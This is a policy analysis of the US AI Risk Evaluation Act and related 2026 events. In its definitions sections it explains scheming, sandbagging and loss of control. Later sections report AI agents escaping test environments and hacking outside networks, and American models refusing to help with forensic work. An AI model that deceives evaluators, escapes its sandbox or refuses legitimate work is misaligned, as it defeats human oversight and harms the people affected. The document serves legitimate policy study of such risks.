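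Lee also warned about China, which plans to lead the world in AI by 2030. He cited David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, who had said the United States would lose the race if American companies could not rely on fair use. Hawley asked whether Baldacci was not also a citizen of the United States, and said Lee was confusing the country's interests with those of a few corporations. Hawley's reply concerns who should bear the cost, not whether Chinese developers would pull ahead. If Meta could have licensed its books for hundreds of millions of dollars, the price was well under 1 percent of what Pritt said the companies were investing. Paying authors that much would be unlikely to decide the race, though getting consent from everyone on the internet might.

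The Senate referred the bill to the Judiciary Committee the day it was introduced, and Congress Docket's *AI Accountability and Personal Data Protection Act* (2025) showed no further action as of June 2026. The White House's AI Action Plan, published two days after the bill was introduced, avoided the copyright question, according to IAPP's *Fair use or free ride*.

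## What the AI Risk Evaluation Act would require

Hawley and Blumenthal introduced the AI Risk Evaluation Act, S. 2938, on September 29, 2025, ten weeks after their training-data bill. It would create a testing program for the most powerful AI models at the Department of Energy, which runs the national laboratories and some of the world's fastest supercomputers. Developers of those models would have to take part and could not release a model otherwise. The bill gives no official the power to keep a model off the market because of a bad test result, though several news reports described the bill as an approval system.

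The *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (U.S. Congress, 2025) has only five sections. Its stated purpose is to give Congress "empirical data, lessons, and insights" for later decisions about regulation. The senators' 2023 framework put licensing first, but this bill postpones it and would give the secretary of energy about a year to recommend a design for a permanent system.

### Which models and which companies

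The bill covers any AI system trained with more than 10^26 operations, which are single steps of arithmetic such as multiplying two numbers. Training a language model takes roughly six operations per parameter (an adjustable number inside the model) for each token (a word or part of a word) in the training data. A model with 1 trillion parameters trained on 20 trillion tokens would need about 6 × 1 trillion × 20 trillion operations, or 1.2 × 10^26, which is slightly above the bill's threshold.

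President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI had already used this figure to decide which developers had to report to the government. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. California's SB 53, which the governor signed on the day the senators introduced their bill, has the same threshold, and so does New York's RAISE Act, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026).

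California also counts computation used for fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, the later stages in which a developer adjusts a model's behavior (Singer and Phillips-Robins, 2025, *California Just Passed the First U.S. Frontier AI Law*). S. 2938 refers only to the computing power a system "was trained" with. Suppose a lab uses 8 × 10^25 operations for initial training and 4 × 10^25 for the later stages. The total is 1.2 × 10^26, so California's law applies. The federal bill probably would too, but the lab could argue that only the initial training counts.

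When the senators wrote the bill, only a handful of models exceeded its computing threshold. The first known model to do so was Grok-3, which Elon Musk's company xAI released in February 2025, according to *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) by Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in computing. Epoch AI forecast about 30 such models by the start of 2027, with a plausible range from 10 to 80, and 235 by 2030. The forecast counted each new training run once, excluding later versions built on it. The bill defines a system as "a particular model, program, or tool," so each later version might count separately, and the department's workload could be much larger than the forecast suggests.

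The threshold stays fixed at 10^26 operations while training runs keep growing. The largest run Epoch AI lists, for Grok 4, took about 5 × 10^26 operations. A speculative estimate on the forum LessWrong, *Model size scaling in 2023-2031*, puts a leading 2026 model at about 1.3 × 10^27, or 13 times the threshold. The threshold once covered only extreme cases, but it would now probably cover most new flagship models from the big American labs.

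The secretary could propose a different definition, but it would take effect only if Congress enacted a joint resolution approving it. A joint resolution has to go through the same steps as an ordinary bill, so the secretary could only suggest changes. The department could not on its own raise the threshold to exempt 200 harmless models, or lower it to cover a small model that helps people make viruses, like the one Brad Smith described to the senators in 2023. As a real example of the second problem, Singer and Phillips-Robins cited the Chinese company DeepSeek, whose latest models fell below 10^26 operations in October 2025, though US government tests had found them far easier to hijack than American models.

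The bill defines a covered developer as anyone who "designs, codes, produces, owns, or substantially modifies" an advanced system for interstate or foreign commerce, including by taking steps to start a training run. This is broader than California's definition, which covers those who train a model or begin to train one. Most of California's duties apply only to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue, and New York exempts universities doing academic research. The federal bill has no revenue threshold or academic exemption. A six-person startup that downloads an open model above the bill's threshold and retrains it heavily would become a covered developer with the same duties as OpenAI. The department or a court would decide how much retraining counts as substantial.

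### What a developer has to hand over

A covered developer must "participate in the program" and provide, on request, whatever the secretary needs to run it. For the developer's own system, that may include, among other things, the underlying code, the training data, the weights, the interface engine or other implementation, and details of the training and architecture. These items would let the department run the model on its own machines and study how the company made it, but they are also most of what a competitor or foreign spy would want.

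Under the bill's text, a developer would owe the department information only "on request", when the secretary asks for it. *Hawley, Blumenthal Introduce Bipartisan AI Evaluation Legislation to Put Americans First* (Senator Hawley's office, 2025) describes the requirement more broadly, as a duty to submit product information before deploying a new system. The bill does not make companies register their models, announce a release date or report that a training run has begun. A strict secretary could send every large lab a standing request for all of this, but the labs would still be complying if a secretary with little interest in AI safety asked for almost nothing.

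The bill bans anyone who has not met these duties from deploying a system. Deploying a system means releasing it, selling it or otherwise providing access to it "outside the custody of the developer," so a company that uses a model only internally has not deployed it.

The definition expressly includes open-source releases, which David Evan Harris had asked the senators in 2024 not to exempt. Because a developer cannot recall an open model, a government test could change what reaches the public only before release. But the ban applies only to a system's developers, who include its owners and anyone who substantially modifies it. The bill would probably not cover a website that copied the files and offered them unchanged.

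The custody phrase leaves some doubt about whether the bill covers chatbots that people use over the internet, since the model never leaves the company's servers. A lawyer could argue that such a model stays in the developer's custody and that the company has therefore not deployed it. The argument would probably fail, because it would exempt nearly every commercial AI product and defeat the purpose of the bill. The senators could remove the doubt by defining deployment as giving access to anyone outside the company.

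### Taking part is not passing

MeriTalk, a news site on government technology, reported that developers would have to participate and submit information. Three other accounts were less accurate and described an approval requirement. Nextgov reported that developers could not deploy a model until it met the bill's "required safety criteria," and that they would pay the fine for each day it operated without "government clearance." Reason's *Josh Hawley and Democrat Allies Target AI* (2025) described "testing and approval before deployment," and Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* referred to "pre-market approvals."

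The bill prohibits a person from deploying an advanced system "unless that person is in compliance with subsection (a)," which contains only the duties to participate and to provide information. The bill sets no safety criteria, so a developer that fulfills these duties meets the only condition for deployment, regardless of the system's test results.

The department's powers fit this reading. The department would offer tests, give each participant a formal report on the risks it finds, and develop "recommended containment protocols" for those risks. It could not order a company to follow the recommendations, and it could not refuse, suspend or withdraw permission to release a model, because the bill creates no such permission.

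The bill would require developers to take part in testing but not to follow the testers' recommendations. If the developer of GPT-12, the hypothetical model that can find flaws in power grid software, joined the program and the testers recommended fixing the danger before release, the bill would still allow the developer to release the model unchanged the next day. Another developer might use the same amount of computation to train a harmless model that is only good at chess, but refuse to hand over its training data. That developer could not legally release the model and would owe at least $1 million for each day it refused.

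The reports of an approval system have some basis, because the bill does not define "participate" or set a deadline for finishing a test. An energy secretary could decide that a company has not participated until the testing is over, and then take a year to finish it. The secretary could also keep asking for more material, and each unanswered request would put the developer out of compliance and bar it from releasing the model. Dean Ball of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, called the bill "a federally mandated veto point on the future of AI," Reason reported. The text does not give the secretary a veto, but a hostile secretary could come close to one through delay.

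Patrick Coyle (2025), who writes about the regulation of chemical plants, reached a similar view in *Review*. He noted that the bill does not authorize the department to regulate AI developers, but he thought that the duty to provide information, backed by a penalty, would make it "a de facto regulatory scheme." He added that nothing in the bill prohibits the department from regulating. A company would have a good argument against this in court, though, because when Congress wants an agency to approve a product, it normally sets out the standard and who applies it, as it did in requiring that new drugs be safe and effective. S. 2938 has no standard, so a secretary who held back a model for being dangerous would have difficulty finding the authority in the text.

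### The fine

Anyone who fails to participate, ignores a request or deploys a model in violation of the ban "shall be fined not less than $1,000,000 per day of the violation." The bill sets no maximum and gives no guidance on when to impose a larger fine.

Suppose a company releases a covered model on January 1 without joining the program, and joins 90 days later. At $1 million a day, it owes at least $90 million. If it had also ignored a request from the secretary for the weights 30 days before the release, the violation would have begun then, and the minimum would be $120 million. During the 90 days after release, the company is breaking both the duty to participate and the ban on deployment. The bill does not make clear whether the company would pay once or twice for each of those days. If it paid twice, the minimum would rise from $120 million to $210 million.

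The largest AI companies have grown since 2025, when Biometric Update reasonably judged the fine "high enough to bite even the sector's largest companies." Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* that Anthropic's revenue rose from $1.4 billion in the third quarter of 2025 to $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026. When the senators introduced the bill on September 29, 2025, Anthropic was taking in about $15 million a day, so the $1 million minimum fine was nearly 7 percent of its daily revenue. By the third quarter of 2026, the company was taking in about $185 million a day, and the minimum fine was about half of 1 percent of that. At that rate, Anthropic takes in the $90 million from the example in less than half a day.

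A company's revenue overstates what it can afford to pay. Anthropic had an operating loss of $567 million in that quarter, and 92 days of minimum fines would have increased that loss by about 16 percent. But a lab that thought a three-month head start was worth more than $90 million might still pay. The fines have no cap, so a court could prevent this by setting a much higher one. For the six-person startup, even one week at the minimum might mean bankruptcy, and a court could not set a lower fine. A fine set as a share of revenue would deter the large lab more and be less likely to bankrupt the startup.

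California's law instead sets a maximum fine of $1 million per violation, and the state's attorney general has to bring the case. The federal bill does not specify who would impose its fine, whether the secretary could do so directly or would need a court, or whether the penalty is civil or criminal. It also does not expressly authorize anyone to seek a court order taking a model off the market.

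### What the testers would look for

The program's main job is to collect data on how likely each advanced system is to cause an "adverse AI incident." The bill defines this as an incident that involves:

- a loss-of-control scenario;
- a risk that a foreign adversary, a foreign terrorist organization or another adversary of the US government will turn the system into a weapon;
- a threat to the safety or reliability of critical infrastructure;
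- "a significant erosion of civil liberties, economic competition, and healthy labor markets";
- scheming behavior; or
- an attempt to carry out any of these.

The Act defines a "loss-of-control scenario" as one in which an AI system acts against its instructions or programming, deviates from rules set by its designers or operators, changes its operating rules or safety constraints without authorization, operates beyond its intended scope, pursues goals its designers or operators did not intend, or subverts oversight or shutdown. The definition also covers a system that "otherwise behaves in an unpredictable manner so as to be harmful to humanity."

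Only that last category mentions harm. Read literally, the rest of the definition covers a chatbot that answers in English after its operator told it to use French. Every model makes such mistakes, so the likelihood of an adverse incident would be close to 100 percent for all of them, and the figure would be useless to Congress. California's definition of catastrophic risk, by contrast, depends on the number of casualties and the cost of the damage. The broad federal definition does little harm to companies, because an incident does not trigger a penalty. But the testers would have to write their own severity scale before their results could be useful.

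The act defines "scheming behavior" more narrowly, as an AI system's behavior "to deceive human designers or operators," including by hiding its true capabilities and objectives or by trying to subvert oversight or shutdown mechanisms. A model would be scheming if it deliberately did badly on a test of its hacking skills so that its developer would think it safe to release. A chatbot that lied to a customer about the price of a flight probably would not be, unless the customer counts as an operator.

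The item on civil liberties and labor markets reflects Hawley's concern for workers, but it is an odd thing to test for. Red-teamers, the experts who attack a system to find its weaknesses, can test in a laboratory whether a model will write malware, but not how many call centers will replace their staff with it, because that depends on prices, managers and customers. The wording, which joins the harms with "and," also seems to require damage to liberties, competition and labor markets all at once, which the senators almost certainly did not intend.

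The bill defines "artificial superintelligence" as a system that has all three of the following characteristics or could easily be modified to have them. The first is the ability to let a device or software operate autonomously for long periods in open-ended environments, in pursuit of broad objectives. The second is cognitive performance that matches or exceeds that of humans "across most domains or tasks." The third is the potential to modify itself in ways that could plausibly escape human control, "posing substantial and unprecedented risks to humanity."

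Writers on AI usually reserve the word "superintelligence" for systems far beyond the best human minds. Under the bill, a system that equals people at most tasks could qualify, though the senators did not specify whether they meant an average person or an expert. Danger is also part of the definition, so a system much cleverer than any human would not count as artificial superintelligence if the company that built it could prove it was safe. The term directly affects only what the department must study and advise on. Developers could build artificial superintelligence without breaking any rule in the bill.

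The department would have 90 days from enactment to set up the program. Its tests would have to be at least as tough as the jailbreaks (tricks to make a model ignore its safety rules) that the department expects in the real world. Its red teams would need skills comparable to those of sophisticated attackers. Where feasible, the department would also arrange classified assessments by independent outsiders, and blind evaluations.

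The developer's duties have no separate start date, so they would begin as soon as the bill became law. For up to three months, companies would have to participate in a program that did not yet exist. A court would be unlikely to fine a company for not participating during that time, but a cautious company might delay a release until the program opened. The ban would probably also cover models already on the market, since a company that keeps selling access to a model is still providing it.

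Blumenthal said in the press release that the program would give the public "the information necessary to benefit from AI promises," but the bill does not require the department to publish anything. The testing is classified, the report on each model goes to the participants, and the secretary's recommendations go to Congress.

### From testing to licensing

Within 360 days of enactment, the secretary would have to send Congress a plan for permanent federal oversight of advanced AI. If the department took the full 90 days to open the program, it would have 270 days left to test models, analyze the results and write the plan. It would then update the plan at least once a year.

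The bill keeps a role for licensing, the 2023 framework's main proposal. The plan must "recommend evidence-based standards, certification procedures, licensing requirements, and regulatory oversight structures" that draw on the test results. Because the plan must recommend licensing and not just consider it, a secretary who opposed it would have to propose some form of it or ignore the instruction, though the proposal could be as weak as the secretary liked. The plan must also outline ways to monitor AI hardware and cloud computing automatically and continuously, and suggest changes to the government's structure or resources, such as a new agency. In 2023, the senators wanted an independent oversight body with licensing power from the start. S. 2938 would instead begin with a year of testing, followed by a recommendation to Congress.

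The program would also have to develop options for preventing or managing artificial superintelligence if it "seems likely to arise," including "potential nationalization or other strategic measures." Nationalization would mean the government taking over an AI company or its models. The department could only draft these options. Congress could ignore the plan, and it would have to pass another law before the government could license a developer or seize a laboratory.

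The program would end seven years after enactment unless Congress renewed it. The duty to participate has no end date, so it would remain in law after the program ended. By then, Congress would have received the first plan and about half a dozen updates. If it had acted on none of them, federal testing under the bill would stop. Epoch AI's forecast implies that hundreds of models would be above the threshold at that point.

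### Does it reach models before release?

Before anyone outside the company uses an AI model, spies can steal it, and it can misbehave while employees use it for their own work. *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act* (2025), by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns against building superintelligence, welcomed the bill but criticized it for not requiring disclosure before training begins or before a company uses a model internally.

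The ban covers only deployment, but the duties to participate and provide information apply to every covered developer, and a company can become one "by taking steps to initiate a training run." Breaching those duties carries a fine of at least $1 million a day, even if the company never releases anything. The secretary could therefore ask for the weights of an unreleased model, and the company would owe the fine if it refused.

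Suppose a lab trains a model with 5 × 10^26 operations, about as many as Grok 4 used, at a constant speed over 100 days. The model crosses the Act's threshold of 10^26 operations on day 20. The lab's engineers start using the finished model on day 110, and the public gets it on day 200. The secretary can ask for the code, the data and the current weights from day 20 at the latest. It is less certain whether the secretary can ask earlier, because the definition of a developer includes someone starting a run, but the definition of an advanced system refers to one that "was trained" with more than 10^26 operations.

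A company could also object that the bill covers only systems for "use in interstate or foreign commerce." On day 110, that argument would be weak for a lab that planned to sell its model, even if only its staff were using it at the time, and stronger for a lab that meant to keep the model for its own research.

But the secretary can ask about a model only if the department knows it exists. The lab has no duty to report the start of its training run or the first day of internal use, so the department might learn about the model from a product announcement on day 200. MIRI's criticism is therefore right about automatic disclosure, but wrong if it means that the government would have no access. The senators could fix most of the problem with one sentence requiring developers to notify the department when they begin a run that they expect to cross the threshold. California's law already deals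 with internal use more directly, by requiring large developers to cover it in their published safety plans and periodically send the state an assessment of any catastrophic risks it creates.

### What the text leaves out

Coyle noted that the bill contains no new funding, so the department would have to pay for testers and computing time out of its existing budget or wait for Congress to appropriate more. The secretary may suggest additional funding in the plan, but the plan is not due until almost a year after the program begins to need the money.

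The bill also sets no security standard for storing what the companies hand over, no limit on how long the department can keep it and no rule on which other agencies may have it. William Saunders told the senators in 2024 that hundreds of OpenAI employees could have stolen the company's best models. Under S. 2938, one department might hold the weights of every leading American model, which would make it a very attractive target for thieves. Coyle warned that the department could share the information on its own initiative or under the Freedom of Information Act, the law that lets the public request government records. Disclosure is a smaller danger than theft because that act exempts trade secrets and officials who leak them can face prosecution, but neither protection would stop a foreign intelligence service from stealing the weights.

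The bill has no preemption clause, so state laws would remain in force. A developer that trains a model with more than 10^26 operations could have to join the federal program and also follow California's and New York's rules. It could comply with all of them, because publishing a safety plan in California does not prevent it from giving the department its model weights.

The bill contains no private right of action, although the senators had made one central to their training-data bill two months earlier. If GPT-12 helped an attacker cut the power to a hospital, the hospital could not sue under S. 2938, even if the developer had never joined the program, and would have to rely on existing law. The department's report on the model might be the hospital's best evidence, but the bill gives the hospital no right to see it.

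Finally, the senators defined an adverse AI incident in detail but did not require companies to report one. Biometric Update pointed out that the bill has no standing system for reporting incidents. California gives large developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident and requires immediate notice if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. Under the federal bill, a lab that caught its model disabling the software monitoring it would have to tell the Department of Energy only if the secretary had asked.

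## The case for and against a testing program at the Department of Energy

Hawley and Blumenthal did not explain why they chose the Department of Energy over the testing center that the Commerce Department already had. In the announcement from Senator Hawley's office, they talked about national security, civil liberties and jobs. Other senators had made the case for the Energy Department in two earlier bills, and Hawley and Blumenthal may have had the same reasons.

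### Laboratories, supercomputers and secrets

Senator Ben Ray Luján introduced the TEST AI Act in 2023. He is a Democrat from New Mexico, where the department has two nuclear weapons laboratories. According to his office's one-page summary, *Testing and Evaluation Systems for Trusted Artificial Intelligence (TEST AI) Act*, the department has "the strongest technical expertise in AI" of any federal agency and is the only one with the computers and data to build and test advanced systems. Under the bill, the department would have worked with the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's technical standards agency, to set up testing facilities, including classified ones if necessary. One cosponsor, John Thune, a South Dakota Republican, is now majority leader and largely decides whether S. 2938 gets a vote.

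Senator Joe Manchin of West Virginia proposed a much bigger program in 2024. His *Department of Energy AI Act* noted that the department's 17 national laboratories employ more than 40,000 scientists, engineers and researchers, and that the department runs classified computers that help maintain the country's nuclear weapons. Manchin wanted the department to study whether AI models could help people make weapons or malware, deceive their operators, or act on their own in ways that conflict with human intentions. The last two dangers are close to what Hawley and Blumenthal later called scheming and loss of control.

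Manchin's bill would have authorized $2.4 billion a year for five years for all of the department's AI research as well as the risk program. It would also have required the department to hire at least 500 researchers. The bill relied on partnerships with companies, whereas S. 2938 would require companies to participate but provides no money. Congress passed neither of the earlier bills before its session ended in January 2025.

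The department's classified work is probably the best reason to have it run the testing program. To find out whether a model can help someone design a nuclear weapon, a tester has to know which of the model's answers are right, and most of that knowledge is secret, so an AI company cannot check the answers by itself. The department has no such advantage in judging whether a model will erode "healthy labor markets," another danger that S. 2938 would have it study.

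### The center at the Commerce Department

The Commerce Department tests AI models through the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the successor to the US AI Safety Institute. CAISI has completed more than 40 evaluations and tested unreleased models, according to AI CERTs, a company that sells professional certifications. Its agreements with developers cover classified and unclassified work, but some labs refuse to give it their models' weights.

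S. 2938 would let the government demand those weights, but Congress could give CAISI the same power, so the case for compulsory testing does not specifically favor the Energy Department. A rival proposal would keep the work at CAISI, move the center out of NIST and authorize $100 million a year for it, according to LawAI, a legal research institute. The government would then not have to build a second group of testers, though CAISI would still need help from the weapons laboratories on nuclear questions.

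The public might also learn less if the Energy Department runs the tests. Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) reports that Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat with her own AI bill, wants the Commerce Department to do this work in the open, "rather than buried inside the national security apparatus." She was not speaking about S. 2938, but its classified tests fit her description. Luján's bill offers a way to use both agencies. Commerce's NIST would contribute its experience in managing AI risks, and the Energy Department would contribute its computers and classified information. S. 2938 mentions neither NIST nor CAISI.

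### Supporters who wanted more

Americans for Responsible Innovation, a nonprofit that campaigns for AI regulation, endorsed the bill the week it came out. The group's president, Brad Carson, called the bill "a serious attempt at creating transparency, accountability, and guardrails," according to FedScoop's *Energy Department would host AI risk program under Senate bill*. Carson argued that if AI companies are right that their systems could surpass human intelligence, Congress needs to take federal oversight seriously.

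MIRI was even more enthusiastic in its November 2025 analysis. It praised the senators for taking superintelligence seriously enough to list nationalization as an option, and hoped the bill would set a precedent for "imposing costs, even small ones, on AI development when necessary." Patrick Coyle warned that the program was "certain to morph into an active regulatory effort." Both thought the program would probably lead to more regulation, and they disagreed mostly about whether that would be good.

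MIRI's main complaint about the bill's scope was that it covers only the United States. If superintelligence is dangerous wherever someone builds it, testing American models only partly protects Americans. MIRI wanted the energy secretary's plan to explain how the United States could be sure that other countries were preventing or controlling the development of superintelligence, most likely through verifiable international agreements. This would be easy to add, because the plan must already propose ways to monitor AI hardware and cloud computing, and inspectors could use the same methods to check compliance with an agreement. Getting China to accept inspectors would be much harder, and no change to S. 2938 could guarantee it.

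An attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 was a real example of the gap MIRI had seen in the bill's treatment of internal use. Five Democratic senators wrote in a letter (Office of Senator Schiff, 2026) that during an internal evaluation, OpenAI's models escaped the test environment and broke into Hugging Face's network without instructions to do so. The Washington Examiner's *Josh Hawley opens investigation into OpenAI agents hacking Hugging Face* put the number of agents in the hundreds. The senators added that Hugging Face had to use a Chinese model to investigate because American models kept refusing to help with the forensic work.

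Companies other than OpenAI also lost control of models during tests. According to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026), Anthropic reported four cases in which its Claude models reached the internet from test environments and entered outside systems without permission, and Meta disclosed a similar incident.

S. 2938 would probably not have prevented the attack on Hugging Face. Its ban on deployment does not cover an internal evaluation, and the department could not have asked for models it did not know about.

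The incidents support testing on the Energy Department's classified computers, which it keeps separate from the public internet. A model there could not have reached Hugging Face. But developers would still run their own evaluations first, on their own machines, where these attacks began. Marius Hobbhahn, the head of Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, told a Senate hearing in September 2026 that Congress should require evaluations during development and internal use. This would address the risk during developers' own testing more directly than moving the final test to a government laboratory.

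### Cost, China and the industry's objections

Reason, a libertarian magazine, argued that the bill would make companies spend time and money "bubble-wrapping" their products when they should be competing with China. It also found the nationalization clause ominous and thought Hawley had exaggerated the threat to jobs. The point about jobs is a fair criticism of Hawley's rhetoric, but it has little bearing on whether the government should test a model for hacking or bioweapons skills. The concern about lost time is more serious, because the bill sets no deadline for the department to finish a test.

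The industry has already objected to such delays. A draft of President Trump's June 2026 executive order on AI would have given the government 90 days to examine a powerful model before release. Trump postponed signing it after industry objections, including some from David Sacks, his former AI adviser, and the final order allowed 30 days, according to PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished*. Companies that found a voluntary 90-day review too long would have even more reason to resist S. 2938, which makes testing compulsory and sets no time limit. The senators could answer much of this objection by adding a deadline.

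But not all the companies oppose compulsory rules. In June, OpenAI proposed a federal framework in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), and by September it was lobbying Congress for mandatory national safety requirements (LaCasse, *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*, 2026). Supporting mandatory rules in general does not commit OpenAI to handing over its code, training data and weights.

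The argument about China also assumes that without a statute, the government would leave companies alone. On June 12, 2026, the Commerce Department used an export-control power to order Anthropic to cut off access to its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for foreign nationals, including foreign employees in the United States. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it shut both models down for everyone within hours. The department lifted the last restrictions 18 days later. It had not disclosed at the time the security concern behind the order, which people later described as a narrow jailbreak.

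The five senators argued that such surprises help China, because customers who cannot rely on American models will look elsewhere. They noted that the share price of one Chinese lab roughly doubled after the shutdown. That is weak evidence, since share prices rise for many reasons, but the argument makes sense. A hospital that builds its software on a model needs to know that the model will still work next week. The senators wanted a statute with clear standards, time limits and a way for companies to appeal. Their letter is a good argument for a testing law but a weaker one for S. 2938, which has none of these features and would leave in place the Commerce Department's power to issue another such order.

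### One vault for the weights

One fear is that spies would steal the collected weights. The department has more practice than an AI company in guarding against spies because it already protects nuclear secrets. But testers have to load the weights onto computers and use them, whereas nuclear secrets can stay in a vault, and the bill allows outside experts to join the work.

The department could avoid much of this risk by testing models on the company's own servers and copying the weights only when a test requires classified data. The department would then have less independence, because the company would control the machines. Manchin's bill included general duties to protect companies' information and build strong cybersecurity into the program. Hawley and Blumenthal could copy those provisions, though they would still need a specific security standard for weights.

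### Choosing the models and measuring the danger

The bill's fixed computing threshold will become less suitable as AI changes. In comments on a draft report about California's AI policy, LawAI warned that models below such a threshold can become more dangerous through distillation (training a small model on the outputs of a large one) or by using more computing power when they answer. LawAI wanted lawmakers to include a way to update the rules. S. 2938 includes one, but it would be very slow because Congress would have to approve every change.

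Still, a company can work out before training whether its model will exceed 10^26 operations. Under Trump's June order, officials identify the models that need attention by measuring their cyber capabilities, so a developer may not know whether a model counts until somebody has tested it. Congress could keep the fixed threshold as the default and let the secretary add a smaller model when there is evidence that it is dangerous. This would cover more risky models without making every small developer guess whether its model is covered.

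Loss of control is harder to test for than knowledge of chemistry. A tester can compare a model's answer about a nerve agent with the correct one, but a model that recognizes a test may behave well only until the test ends. Hobbhahn wanted developers to preserve chains of thought, the reasoning that models write out as they work, to help trace what an agent did and why. The department could request these records under S. 2938, but the bill does not require companies to keep them.

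The department would also have to prepare extensively before its test results meant much. A commentary from the Institute for Security and Technology (2026) criticized OpenAI's federal framework as a list of obligations that is "really a sequence with unstated prerequisites." Outside audits and tests for severe risks depend on other work that has to be finished first. S. 2938 has the same weakness, because its 90-day deadline and lack of funding leave little time or money to develop tests.

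The Anthropic shutdown shows what can happen when officials have a test result but no agreed way to judge how serious it is. The five senators asked the administration how it would tell an isolated jailbreak from a fixable flaw or an ability too dangerous to release. The Energy Department would face the same question with every model it tested.

Supporters could answer that unreliable tests are a reason to start collecting data now. A false alarm would also do less damage under S. 2938 than under the licensing system the senators proposed in 2023, because the department could not block a release over a bad result. This is probably the best argument for requiring evaluation before licensing. But the bill offers less protection if a model hides its abilities and gets a clean report, because the company and Congress may then trust the model more than they should.

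### A year without a vote

The Senate referred S. 2938 to the Commerce Committee, although the Energy Department would run the program. As of June 2026, the U.S. Congress record for the bill showed no action after the referral. The committee's chair, Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, was instead working with Thune and Klobuchar on a different AI bill, Roll Call reported. The committee's senior Democrat, Maria Cantwell of Washington, called for "independent testing and real safeguards" but was not part of the negotiations on that bill.

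The break-ins gave Hawley and Blumenthal a chance to revive their bill. In early September 2026, an Anthropic researcher, Jacob Coxon, resigned and warned that the race to build self-improving AI could lead to human extinction. Within about a week, the senators wrote to congressional leaders asking for a vote on S. 2938. According to Solender, they said the attacks had "removed lingering doubts" about whether agents can damage computer systems, and that "industry-led evaluations are not enough." Hawley also opened an investigation into the Hugging Face attack and sent Altman 16 questions.

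Hawley described the bill as a modest step, telling Roll Call that he welcomed the fact that the administration was already doing some testing informally and wanted to "put a little more process around it." The bill would do much more than that, because it would require companies to hand over their weights or pay at least $1 million a day. But his description made it easier for Republicans to support the bill without criticizing the president.

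House Speaker Mike Johnson, a Louisiana Republican, was not persuaded, saying that AI companies could "self-police" and that a moratorium would cost the United States its lead over China. He also signaled that the House would not act before a six-week recess that lasted until after the November elections. His answer did not address S. 2938, which would not pause AI development. A stronger version of his argument is that open-ended testing could delay models long enough to have an effect similar to a moratorium.

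Trump called the idea that AI would destroy humanity a hoax. He wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president, and that the government already had "tremendous" criminal and regulatory power over the companies. The Anthropic shutdown partly supports his claim about government power, since officials took two leading models off the market in hours. But they used a rule about foreign nationals, and acted only after Anthropic had released the models. The power to take a model off the market also does not help officials discover that it is dangerous.

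Other Senate Republicans were not in a hurry either. John Barrasso of Wyoming, Thune's deputy, did not expect a vote on any AI measure that session. Kennedy, who had his own plan for an AI "kill switch," thought a broader AI bill would be impossible before the elections and probably afterward, according to *Congress' AI safety window is closing* (Everett and Gold, 2026).

On September 16, ARI and a group of other organizations wrote to Senate leaders asking for independent evaluations and mandatory safety standards set by the government. ARI (2026) wanted tests before companies used their models internally as well as before public release. S. 2938, which ARI had welcomed a year earlier, would meet the request for compulsory evaluation but contains no safety standards.

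On September 30, at a hearing on rogue AI agents, Blumenthal again urged colleagues to support the testing program. Hawley, who led the hearing as chair of a Homeland Security subcommittee, used it partly to promote a separate bill on liability for hacking by agents. Most of the subcommittee's Republicans talked instead about China or the benefits of AI, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026). Joni Ernst of Iowa said that people had fears about the technology but that "we must continue to innovate." Trump had secured a voluntary commitment from six companies the day before the hearing, but Andy Kim of New Jersey, the senior Democrat, saw a growing understanding that such commitments would not be enough.

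### The White House's voluntary route

The administration did not follow Trump's view that no new guardrails were necessary. *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance* (Klare, 2026) describes two directives that Trump issued in June 2026 as a shift toward caution. One of them, the executive order of June 2, set up a classified process for measuring models' cyber capabilities and invited developers to give the government up to 30 days of access, according to Skadden's *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* (2026). JURIST's *Trump signs executive order calling for government access to frontier AI models* lists Defense, Treasury, Homeland Security and Commerce among the departments involved, but not Energy.

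The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, noted that the administration reportedly finished a framework for these reviews in early August but did not publish it. Advocacy groups asked for its release in ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), arguing that Congress needed to see it while writing its own rules. LaCasse reported that Protect Democracy, a nonprofit, sued to obtain the document. Without it, outsiders cannot tell what the government tests for or what it does with a bad result.

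On September 29, Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, NVIDIA, OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("Super Intelligence" is the administration's name for AI). Under the two-page accord, each company should monitor its models' abilities and behavior during training and use, and make sure they do not hack into systems in unintended ways. An internal team and then an outside auditor should check that these controls work. A committee of independent board members should receive the reports and make sure the company fixes any problems. The accord creates no legal duties, Mascellino reported, though Trump called it "morally binding."

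The White House's AI task force adopted its charter in October, according to *White House’s AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026). On December 3, it agreed with the companies on the first deadlines. Each company has until December 31 to form its internal team and hire an auditor, but faces no penalty for missing the date, according to *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* (Faisal, 2026). *特朗普AI任务组设年底大限 六巨头须聘外部审计师* (中财网, 2026) reports that the companies also promised a plan for cybersecurity and biosecurity controls by the end of the year and minimum standards for internal controls by the end of January. Board reviews are due to start in January, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026).

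| | AI Risk Evaluation Act | June 2026 order | September 2026 accord |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who takes part | Every developer of a model above 10^26 operations | Developers that volunteer | The companies that signed |
| Who does the checking | Energy Department testers | Federal agencies | The company's own team and an auditor it hires |
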